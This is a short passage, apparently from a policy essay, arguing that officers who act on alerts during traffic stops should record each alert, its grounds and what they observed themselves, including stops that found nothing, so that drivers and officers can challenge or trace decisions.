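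Operators and the people they police would both benefit if officers had to record each alert, the grounds they received and what they saw for themselves. An innocent driver could challenge the right part of the decision, and an officer given a misleading alert could show where it came from. The record would have to include stops that found nothing, because those drivers seldom end up in court and so nobody else is likely to count them.
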